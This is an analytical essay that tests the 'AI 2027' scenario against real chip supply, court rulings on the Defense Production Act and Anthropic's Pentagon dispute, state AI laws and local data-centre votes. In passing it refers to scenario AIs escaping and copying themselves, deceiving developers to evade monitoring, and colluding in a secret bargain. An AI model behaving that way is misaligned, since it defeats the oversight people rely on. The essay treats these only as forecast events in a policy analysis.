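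Wafer supply is the clearest case of a supplier departing from the scenario. Dean thought wafers were "very unlikely" to limit AI chips before 2028. If the slowdown he projected after 2027 started a year early, the world would have about 82 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027 instead of 100 million, and would reach 100 million about three months late.

TSMC also decides who gets its wafers, partly because it doesn't ration them by price. Wei told shareholders in June that prices would stay stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*), although a week later TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026) expected a 15% rise for 3-nanometre wafers. Even that rise would be tiny for a lab. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3-nanometre wafer at about $20,000, so a 15% rise would add $3,000, or $125 a die if the wafer yields only 24 of them. By comparison, Nvidia's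 H100 sold for $34,000. TSMC could charge far more and still sell all its wafers.

Wei says TSMC does not "play favorites among our customers" (Wccftech, *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*), but it still has to divide its wafers among them. In September TSMC was adjusting its allocation, with Nvidia and Apple taking the most and Amazon's chip unit getting more 3-nanometre capacity (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Some orders had already moved to other manufacturers and packaging firms by July (Chen 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*). These choices barely change the world's total chip supply, but they can change which lab leads. More capacity for Amazon, for example, could help Anthropic, which runs many of its models on Amazon's chips.

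Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging limited chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then became the tighter limit. It also reports that all three memory makers are effectively sold out and that the shortage is likely to last through 2027. Large customers reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and its ASML machines.

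AI compute kept growing through the memory shortage because the shortage affected other buyers instead. The companies that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones, cars and games consoles, and demand for AI chips drove up prices in all of these industries in 2025, according to Epoch AI. By selling to AI companies first, memory makers helped compute stay on or above the scenario's curve. They can't do this indefinitely. If AI took half of all memory, for example, taking the other half would only double its supply, less than one year's growth at the current rate.

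Epoch AI estimates that four American designers used over 90% of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic wafers. AI companies can therefore still get more of TSMC's output by outbidding phone makers, at least until few other buyers are left for wafers too.

The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and in April 2025 it extended the rules to the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied against the restrictions, and the government partly loosened them later that year. In AI 2027, the White House tightens the restrictions and never loosens them.

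While factories are sold out, a chip made for China uses memory and wafers that could have gone into a chip for an American lab, so looser controls mostly move compute from one country to the other. Controls on memory had the opposite effect. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, just before new American rules closed that market, and by late 2025 the four American designers were using nearly all the world's supply. China still gets compute despite the controls. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Dean estimates that in late 2024 China was using about half of the AI compute owned outside the US and China's four big tech companies, much of it in Malaysia and Singapore.

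### Could a supplier stop a takeoff?

ASML easily passes one of the three tests, since nobody else makes its machines, but it fails the test of timing. A machine has to be installed in a factory before it can make chips, so a refusal to supply machines in mid-2027 would barely affect the compute that exists that December.

TSMC could act faster, and labs can't replace it either, but it doesn't know what its chips are for and has a strong commercial incentive to keep delivering them.

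Nvidia is easier to replace than you would expect from its market share. Shipments of TPUs, Google's own chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to about 2 million H100-equivalents. Broadcom, which supplies them, expects its AI chip revenue to double in fiscal 2027 and again in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Broadcom Targets $115B AI Revenue in FY27, Nearly 2X FY26* (2026).

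Google comes closest to passing all three tests. It has its own frontier lab, so it can guess what a rival's results mean. It holds more AI compute than any other company, sells TPUs to Anthropic and rents compute to both Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that rents out compute can also act at once, without waiting for a factory. Such companies have the same opening in the scenario, because Dean expects the leading lab to own only about 6% of the world's compute in late 2027 while using 15–20%. The lab rents the rest, possibly in part from competitors. Anthropic has already agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

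In AI 2027, the trailing labs respond to OpenBrain's lead by lobbying for regulation. If one of them also rented OpenBrain its computers, it could threaten to shut them off, though nobody in the story tries this. Shutting them off would break a contract, and the President, who by then supports OpenBrain, could use the Defense Production Act to keep them running. But even a dispute of a few weeks would matter in the autumn of 2027.

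Epoch AI makes the strongest case that suppliers will set the pace, though for slightly later dates. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, they will have about 80% within five years. After that, their compute can grow only as fast as chip factories expand. Continuing to grow fourfold would then require more than doubling yearly spending from about $1 trillion, which Epoch thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy.

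The AI Futures Project attributes most of its uncertainty about dates to how capable a given amount of compute will make an AI, which it can track directly, rather than to compute itself. When it allows for slower growth in training compute and in the number of researchers, its projected takeoff moves from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Epoch suggests that the labs' compute growth could slow around 2029, which falls inside the later window. The more slowly AI progresses, the more likely a chip shortage is to come before takeoff.

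## Courts

A company that receives an order under the Defense Production Act can challenge it in court. No company in AI 2027 does so, even when the President uses the Act in November 2027, in the slowdown ending, to effectively close the AI projects of the five trailing American companies and have most of their compute sold to OpenBrain.

In the August entry, where officials first draw up the plan, Kokotajlo and colleagues note that it would be a "legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. By the November entry, the executives have agreed to cooperate. They "don't launch lawsuits", and they accept token payments for the compute. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain, and some of them get seats on the committee that runs it.

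The scenario therefore doesn't assume that courts are powerless here. It assumes that nobody with a good case will go to one.

### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, a few months into the Korean War. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Production Act*, the original law included Title I, which lets the President put defence orders ahead of a company's other work, and Title II, which let the government requisition property and facilities. Title I also covers the allocation of "materials, services, and facilities", according to the U.S. Code's *Defense Production Act of 1950*. Nicastro (2024), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, told a House committee that Title II lapsed on 30 June 1953.

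The legality of the November step depends on which of these two powers it resembles. Renting out computers is a service, so Title I might let the President order cloud companies to serve OpenBrain first. Closing five research projects and making their owners sell the hardware looks much more like requisition. The government could call the sale an allocation, but its opponents would reply that Congress had no reason to write Title II if Title I already allowed forced sales.

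Presidents have stretched the Act far with little trouble. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that administrations of both parties have made it a general-purpose tool for intervening in the economy. In October 2026, the Trump administration was using money from the Act to raise fuel production (CBS News, *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*). But a refinery that receives a subsidy has no reason to sue, so this record is weak evidence of what would happen if a President used the Act to take something.

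The closest real example is from February 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without restrictions. AP's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* cites experts who thought this would be unprecedented and might end up in court. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief on Anthropic's side, thought that whether the Act allowed this depended on what exactly the government demanded. He wrote in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the Act's ambiguities "cut both ways".

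### Who could sue if the chief executives don't

A federal court hears a case only from someone with *standing*. The person suing must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that the defendant's conduct causes and a ruling can remedy. An agreement among chief executives doesn't remove anyone else's standing.

Shareholders would have the most obvious complaint. AI 2027 values the world's AI compute at $1 trillion in 2026, so the 30% that changes hands would be worth around $300 billion, and probably more by late 2027. The executives give this up for nominal payments and receive a share of control over a superintelligence. Shareholders could cite this as unusually strong evidence that directors put their own interests first.

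Shareholders might struggle to collect damages, because the Act protects anyone who complies with an order made under it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. It is less clear whether this protects executives who negotiated the order in advance, but shareholders would do better to ask a judge to stop the sale than to seek damages afterwards.

Lenders who financed the data centres would also have a strong case, because a token payment wouldn't cover the loans. Customers who lost access to a closed lab's models would have a weaker one, since their contracts probably let the lab withdraw a model. States could point to lost tax revenue, or to the shares their pension funds hold.

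The litigation over President Trump's emergency tariffs shows that minor players do sue when large companies hold back. A wine importer, an educational toy company and a dozen states were among those who sued, while most of the biggest importers stayed out at first. The Anthropic dispute is less clear evidence. The court records in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* list investors and technology trade associations only as friends of the court, who submit arguments without being parties. They didn't need to sue because Anthropic already had, so nobody knows whether they would have sued alone.

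Stopping Agent-4 would be much harder than stopping the sale. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to halt American work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it would destroy the Earth. An appeals court decided in 2010 that a speculative fear didn't give one of them standing, and by then the machine was running. A citizen who sued over Agent-4 in October 2027 would have better evidence, the safety team's leaked memo, but a judge could easily decide that the fear of an AI takeover was speculative too.

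### How a judge stops the government

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours or days, and it normally lasts up to two weeks. A preliminary injunction takes longer to get but lasts until the end of the case. Whoever loses can appeal and ask the higher court for a *stay*, which suspends the decision during the appeal.

Judges ask much the same four questions about injunctions and stays. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit listed them in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), its order refusing Anthropic a stay: whether the applicant is likely to win, whether it will suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, whether a stay would injure the other side, and where the public interest lies. If the other side is the government, the last two questions become one.

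The rival labs could have trouble meeting the requirement of irreparable harm. The D.C. judges accepted that Anthropic's financial losses were irreparable because it could not recover them even if it won. But the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes, so its lawyers could argue that payment would fully compensate the labs. The labs' investors would reply that no payment could restore a research project closed in the months that decided who built superintelligence. That argument would persuade a judge only if the judge accepted much of AI 2027's forecast.

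If the government ignores an order, the judge can hold officials in contempt and fine or jail them. But the marshals who enforce court orders work for the Justice Department. In April 2025 Judge James Boasberg found probable cause to hold officials in criminal contempt over deportation flights, and appeals were still delaying the inquiry at the end of that year. The legal site Lawfare tracks government non-compliance in detention cases.

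Defying a court would work less well in the November step, because the government needs the companies' help. Five companies have to hand over their data centres, and managers who did so after an injunction could be in contempt of court. A President could send in officials or soldiers, but they would have to run the machines without the people who know how. This protection weakens as AIs become able to do that work.

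### Fifty-five days in 1952

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the most famous American case about government seizure of private industry, is a counterexample to the claim in an AI 2027 footnote that courts are too slow, deferential and out of the loop.

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The next day, a judge refused the companies' request for a temporary order blocking the seizure. On 29 April a different judge ruled the seizure illegal, but an appeals court suspended that ruling a day later. The Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, before the appeals court had decided it. It ruled 6–3 against Truman on 2 June, and he gave the mills back.

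The Defense Production Act came up in that case too. Title II was still in force in 1952, but Truman hadn't used it because, the government explained, its procedure was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". A President in 2027 would have less power to seize property under the Act than Truman had.

Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown* is now the usual guide to such disputes. Under it, a President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against what Congress wants. If a court agreed that selling the rivals' compute to OpenBrain was an allocation under Title I, the President would be in the strongest position. If it decided that the sale was instead a requisition, the lapse of Title II would count heavily against the President.

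But the government held the mills for almost all of those 55 days. Truman could return them in roughly the state he had found them in, while OpenBrain couldn't undo the research it had done on its rivals' chips in the meantime or unlearn what their staff had told it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A similar dispute reached the courts in 2026. The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses, but Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. At a meeting on 24 February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. He said that if it missed the deadline, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

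Anthropic missed the deadline. The President told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, because the Pentagon had relied on two laws and challenges to them go to different courts.

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, Lin delayed the order for a week so that the government could seek an emergency stay. The government appealed but never asked for one. In the final judgment of 27 August, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them. Lin also pointed out that Hegseth's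 threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential, which made little sense if the company was dangerous.

In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to suspend the Pentagon's other designation. The court weighed a limited financial risk to one company against judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", and sided with the military without ruling on whether the designation was legal. It also sped up the case, and on 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from doing national-security work.

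The two courts also saw the technical facts differently. Lin stressed the undisputed fact that Anthropic has no access to Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, while Katsas worried about what Anthropic might build into the model beforehand. A court asked about Agent-4 would find the technical facts much harder to establish, since OpenBrain's own researchers disagree about what their model is doing.

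Neither case is over. Lin's injunction stands while the government's appeal continues, and the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling lets the Pentagon punish companies that refuse its demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

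Anthropic's lawsuit counts only partly against AI 2027's assumption that the labs won't sue. Anthropic was still doing well when it sued, and it had little to lose because the government was already cutting it off. The executives in AI 2027 are losing the race and get a share of the winner. Anthropic and the Pentagon also kept negotiating during the dispute, so a lawsuit doesn't rule out a deal and might even help a lab get a better one.

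### How these speeds fit the scenario

AI 2027 doesn't give an exact date for the November takeover. If somebody sued on 15 November 2027 and the case moved as fast as one of these, the rulings would arrive on the following dates.

| Ruling | Days after the seizure or lawsuit | Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain has by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic wins its first injunction | 17 | 2 December 2027 | Models about level with DeepCent's |
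| Steel companies win their first injunction | 21 | 6 December 2027 | The same |
| D.C. Circuit refuses Anthropic a stay | 30 | 15 December 2027 | The same |
| Supreme Court rules on the steel mills | 55 | 9 January 2028 | Safer-2, or nearly |
| Anthropic wins its final judgment in California | 171 | 4 May 2028 | Superintelligence, since April |
| D.C. Circuit rules against Anthropic | 200 | 2 June 2028 | The same |
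| Supreme Court strikes down the emergency tariffs | 312 | 22 September 2028 | The same |

Most final rulings come too late, so the result would depend on whether a judge granted a preliminary injunction and whether a higher court suspended it. Judges make those decisions quickly and with limited evidence, and the D.C. Circuit did so without deciding who was right about the law.

Lawsuits between companies, or between a government and a company that wants to delay, are far slower. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. The House of Representatives subpoenaed the former White House lawyer Don McGahn in April 2019 and heard his testimony in June 2021. AI 2027 is right that Congress's October subpoenas would achieve little if the government resisted them in court.

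The tariff case is somewhere in between. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a 1977 emergency-powers law didn't let the President impose tariffs. The ruling suggests that the justices would also read the Defense Production Act narrowly, even if the President invoked national security. But lower courts had ruled against the tariffs in May and August 2025, and importers kept paying them during the appeals. On the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, the President also announced new tariffs under a different law. Semiconductor tariffs, which matter more to AI labs, rest on a third law.

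### Agreements between labs

Courts could also stop companies from slowing AI down. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The case looks weak if it rests only on those statements, because supporting a policy in public is very different from agreeing to restrict output. But the risk of such a suit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against safety talks with rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow such talks.

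The merger in AI 2027 would raise the same antitrust problem on a much larger scale, since it combines six competing labs into one. The Defense Production Act could help, because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they join a government-sponsored voluntary agreement. The Attorney General must first publish a finding that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. That would make the merger hard to arrange quietly, although five companies with thousands of employees would struggle to close their AI projects in secret anyway.

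### What blocking the transfer would do

An injunction against the November transfer of rivals' compute to OpenBrain could make AI 2027's happier ending less likely. By then OpenBrain has given up its lead to rebuild its models more safely, and it uses that compute to regain it. In February 2028 its progress multiplier is 200, compared with 150 for DeepCent.

Without the transfer, OpenBrain would have two-fifths as much compute. In Tadepalli's model, its multiplier would fall to about 132, below DeepCent's. The multiplier would fall further if OpenBrain could also run fewer copies of its AI researcher. The exact figure means little at these speeds, but OpenBrain's lead is small enough that it would disappear under most reasonable estimates. The committee would then have to choose again between safety and staying ahead of China.

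A successful suit would leave five other American labs in business, and a small group of executives and officials would no longer control most of the country's advanced AI. People who worry more about a power grab than about China might prefer that outcome. The government would probably try to get around the ruling, for example by renting the rivals' compute under Title I instead of buying it.

### Which steps a court would reach

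| Step in AI 2027 | Who could go to court | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain sidelines or fires staff for their politics or safety views (May 2027) | The staff | Too late to get their jobs back, but the lawsuit could reveal the project |
| The government wiretaps OpenBrain employees (August) | The government, which normally needs a secret court's approval | Approval is likely, and the employees never find out |
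| A contract amendment creates the Oversight Committee (October) | Nobody obvious | None |
| The committee votes on Agent-4 (October) | Nobody obvious | None |
| The President closes five rivals and moves their compute (November, slowdown ending) | Shareholders, lenders, states | A court could block it |
| Washington requires tracking hardware in all chips (December, slowdown ending) | Chip companies | Delay |
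| The government waives rules in special economic zones (2028) | Neighbours, states | Delay at particular sites |
| The American and Chinese AIs make a secret bargain (2028) | Nobody who knows about it | None |

The only step a court could plausibly block is in the slowdown ending. In the race ending, the President never uses the Defense Production Act, and the decisions that lead to disaster are a company's private choices about how to use its own software. Neither a committee vote nor a contract amendment that both sides want causes an injury that a judge would recognise.

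The dismissals in May might matter more than anything else before the takeover, though they look minor. OpenBrain fires people who have worked inside the project, some of them for their political views or because managers fear they will become whistleblowers. California law protects employees' political activity, so some would have a claim against the company. The government would answer that they had failed to get security clearances, and courts are very reluctant to review clearance decisions. It would also ask the judge to seal anything secret.

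Even so, a complaint filed in May could alert the public five months before the leak to the *New York Times*. Lawsuits often reveal information that neither side would have published. AI 2027 quotes an email, released in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever warned about an "AGI dictatorship". The Anthropic case put on the record private emails between Amodei and a senior Pentagon official, along with the four-page memo that was the government's entire justification for its ban.

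## Legislatures

What a court can do about a lab depends partly on the laws a legislature has already passed. In AI 2027, Congress is the only legislature that acts, and it does very little. American law spreads the relevant powers across federal, state and local government. Congress can grant or refuse funding, require licences and reports, compel testimony and override state law. States can regulate the companies that operate there, and counties and towns largely decide what can be built within their borders.

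| Power | What happens in AI 2027 | What a legislature could do |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Congress passes relief payments | Refuse to fund the Pentagon's contract with OpenBrain |
| Licensing and reporting duties | Rival labs lobby for rules in July 2027, too late | Make labs report models that they use only in-house |
| Subpoenas | Congress sends them after the October leak | Question insiders before anyone leaks |
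| Overriding state law (pre-emption) | A footnote lists it among the favours the White House can do OpenBrain | Cancel or protect the states' rules |
| Land and power | Governments waive rules in special zones in 2028 | Stop or delay data centres |

In the slowdown ending, the rival labs accept token payments for compute worth around $300 billion. At market price, OpenBrain would probably have needed public money. Only Congress can appropriate that, so the merger would have had to wait for a vote, giving Congress a larger role than it has in the story.

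Subpoenas could also come earlier than they do in AI 2027. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that after the elections of 3 November 2026, Senator Ed Markey said tech chief executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". The new Congress meets in January 2027, nine months before the subpoenas in the scenario. But an early subpoena helps only if a committee knows what to ask for, and a company that resists can prolong the dispute for years.

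### How long a law takes

In September 2028, the scenario's Vice President tells voters that Congress would be "much too slow" to control the AIs. The table tests this claim against four real laws. Its last column shows when each would have taken effect if introduced on 1 July 2027, at the start of the month in which OpenBrain announces AGI.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | In force | Days from introduction to force | Same pace from 1 July 2027 |
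|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal pandemic relief (CARES Act) | 19 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 8 | 9 July 2027 |
| California's SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 359 | June 2028 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 5 March 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 667 | April 2029 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 24 January 2025 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 707 | June 2029 |

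The state introduction dates come from *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA), *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (Kris Yotam's wiki) and the bill tracker BillTrack50.

Congress passed a relief act worth about $2.2 trillion in eight days in 2020, so it can act within a takeoff. At the scenario's October multiplier of 50, OpenBrain would make just over a year of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time. But the Senate passed the act 96–0, the President wanted it, and hardly anyone stood to lose from it. A law to shut down Agent-4 would face a very rich opponent and probably a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override. The footnote in AI 2027 also calls Congress "too divided", which seems a better reason than slowness to expect little from it.

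All three state bills were already before their legislatures when the scenario came out on 3 April 2025. The states therefore started early enough for the scenario's timeline, even though this test would put all three laws after superintelligence. SB 53 has been in force throughout 2026, and most provisions of the other two take effect on 1 January 2027, the month in which OpenBrain decides to hold back Agent-2.

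The dates also overstate how long legislators need. The drafters of SB 315 based it largely on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The bill was introduced in January 2025, before either law existed, so it must have changed almost completely afterward. New York later replaced much of the RAISE Act through an amending bill that passed the Senate 58–1 and went from introduction to signature in 78 days (AI Law Wiki gives the dates). Legislators then gave companies another nine months to prepare. California's count, however, leaves out a failed first attempt, a stricter bill called SB 1047 that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025).

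### What the state laws would have revealed

Under SB 53, the largest AI developers have four main duties, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025). They must publish a safety framework, post a report before making a new frontier model available to third parties, send risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, and report critical safety incidents. They don't need a licence or any other permission from the state to train or release a model.

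The public report would not have covered Agent-2, because OpenBrain doesn't offer that model to third parties. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't know about Agent-2 in AI 2027 for the same reason. OpenBrain's first report of 2027 would probably have come in July, and it would have described Agent-3-mini.

According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself and avoid detection if it wanted to. A summary that mentioned this finding could reach the state by April, three months before the public learns anything.

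This would add one office to the few people who know, but the office couldn't do much with the information. It can't order a lab to stop, the company writes the summary itself, and the law exempts the summaries from California's Public Records Act, as Plural Policy reports. From 2027 the office must also publish a yearly report on safety incidents, but with the details anonymised and combined.

Agent-4 might have triggered the duty to report incidents. Under SB 53, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer has 15 days to report one (72 hours in New York). The safety team's September memo describes roughly this behaviour, so a report could have been due before the leak in October. But OpenBrain's leaders consider the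 evidence circumstantial, and their lawyers would presumably advise them that no incident had occurred.

SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities. Some of the staff OpenBrain fires in May 2027 would have had a legal way to report such risks five months before the leak, although the law doesn't protect employees for giving a memo to the *New York Times*.

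Illinois comes closest to forcing OpenBrain to accept outside scrutiny. SB 315 requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, with rules on the auditors' access and on publishing the results, and the safety framework must cover internal use. However, the audits don't start until 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins, another law firm. In the race ending, superintelligence arrives a month earlier. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and OpenBrain spends $3 million on compute about every 40 minutes in 2026.

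New York's law may be the easiest to strengthen. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad rulemaking authority, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the department might be able to require more detail without another bill.

### Pre-emption and Anthropic's bill

Federal law could remove all of these duties. A President can't cancel a state law by decree, although the footnote in AI 2027 treats pre-emption as something the White House can deliver. President Trump issued an executive order against state AI regulation in December 2025, but New York's governor signed the RAISE Act shortly afterwards (Morrison Foerster, *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed in July.

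In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft AI bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national rules on transparency, independent audits and incident reporting (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

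Meanwhile Anthropic was sending congressional offices a bill of its own, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model. The bill would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

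*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both would pre-empt SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Anthropic's bill sets no standards for the outside evaluators, who can certify themselves, and doesn't let the Commerce Department set any. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the bill doesn't mention the harm of not blocking it.

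This procedure probably would not have stopped Agent-4. In October 2027 the evidence against it is a set of odd test results that OpenBrain's own researchers interpret differently, and a judge would have to conclude from them that a disaster was imminent. Pre-emption could also keep early information about the models from California's emergency office, which would otherwise have been one of the few bodies outside the federal executive branch to receive it.

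The draft does have some advantages. It would require an evaluator who found an imminent risk to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and Hashim thinks its provisions on security, escaped models and automated AI research improve on the FRONTIER Act. It is also understandable that a company the Pentagon had tried to ban would want a judge between the government and a lab.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had asked what the company's proposals would look like as a bill, and that the company had shared the draft with a small number of offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people read a circulated bill as a statement of what its author wants, so it becomes the anchor for later bargaining. Both can be right, since few congressional staff can draft rules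 for frontier models, and the companies with that expertise are the ones the rules would bind. That influence has limits once the text is public. Anthropic promised within days to rewrite its wording on pre-emption.

On one view, legislatures mostly ratify what labs and executives have already decided, and AI 2027 loses little by ignoring them. State lawmaking gives this view a lot of support. California's legislature changed SB 53 significantly at the request of AI developers, according to City & State (2025), and New York's governor then opened talks on the RAISE Act with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53. Developers that already publish the required information in model cards, the documents that accompany a new model, automatically comply with California's rules on public reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025).

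The view seems right about most of what these laws contain but less convincing about their effects. A rule that only makes an existing practice compulsory starts to matter when a lab has a reason to drop the practice, as OpenBrain does in 2027. Illinois's audits also go beyond anything California or New York required.

### The votes of 3 November 2026

Local governments have been much less accommodating. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them and won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

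Ohio alone had 21 data centre measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Granville, Piqua and three other towns banned data centres outright, and four more banned any that use over 25 megawatts. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's data centres draw 2 gigawatts in late 2025, so under a 25-megawatt limit the company would have needed 80 sites. Some of the other results, including several in Illinois, were only advisory. Voters' complaints were about electricity bills, pollution, water use and noise, and had little to do with superintelligence.

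A few votes have affected specific projects. In June, 88% of voters in Monterey Park, California, voted to ban data centres (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). The ban stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*. In Janesville, Wisconsin, voters must now approve any project over $450 million on the site of a former General Motors plant, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion, 800-megawatt campus (Ballotpedia).

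Other projects have continued despite local opposition. Port Washington, another Wisconsin city, voted about two to one in April to restrict future data centres (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*), but construction continued on the $15 billion campus there for OpenAI and Oracle. When Tucson's city council refused in August 2025 to annex the site of a large data centre, the developer kept the site outside the city limits and redesigned the data centre to cool without city water.

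### What a refusal does to building schedules

OpenBrain uses 2 gigawatts to power 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or 0.8 gigawatts per million. At that ratio, the Janesville campus would hold about a million. If OpenBrain had counted on the whole campus as part of the 15 million H100-equivalents it uses in late 2027 and could not replace it, losing it would set the company back about 18 days. Losing a campus the size of Port Washington's, which is 3.5 gigawatts according to Ballotpedia, would set it back about three months.

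Refusals across the country could together have a larger effect. The table assumes that a lab's compute would otherwise grow fourfold a year and that refusals affect the same share of its new capacity every year.

| Share of new capacity affected | Delay if it opens 12 months late | Delay if it opens 24 months late | Delay if nobody ever builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 months | 0.9 months | 0.9 months |
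| 20% | 1.4 months | 1.8 months | 1.9 months |
| 50% | 4.1 months | 5.5 months | 6.0 months |

At this rate of growth, a data centre that opens two years late is nearly as bad for the lab as one that never opens. But the delays stay short unless refusals affect a large share of what the lab is building. That hasn't happened yet, because developers refused by one county can try another of the more than 3,000 in the US.

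The delays in the table also assume that the chips sit idle. TSMC had no spare wafers in December 2026, and as long as chips are scarcer than buildings, a lab that loses a site can often install its chips somewhere else. As a rough check, Epoch AI's estimates put the chips sold but not yet running at the end of 2025 at less than four months of that year's deliveries. Installation could easily take that long under normal conditions, so the backlog is weak evidence of a shortage of sites.

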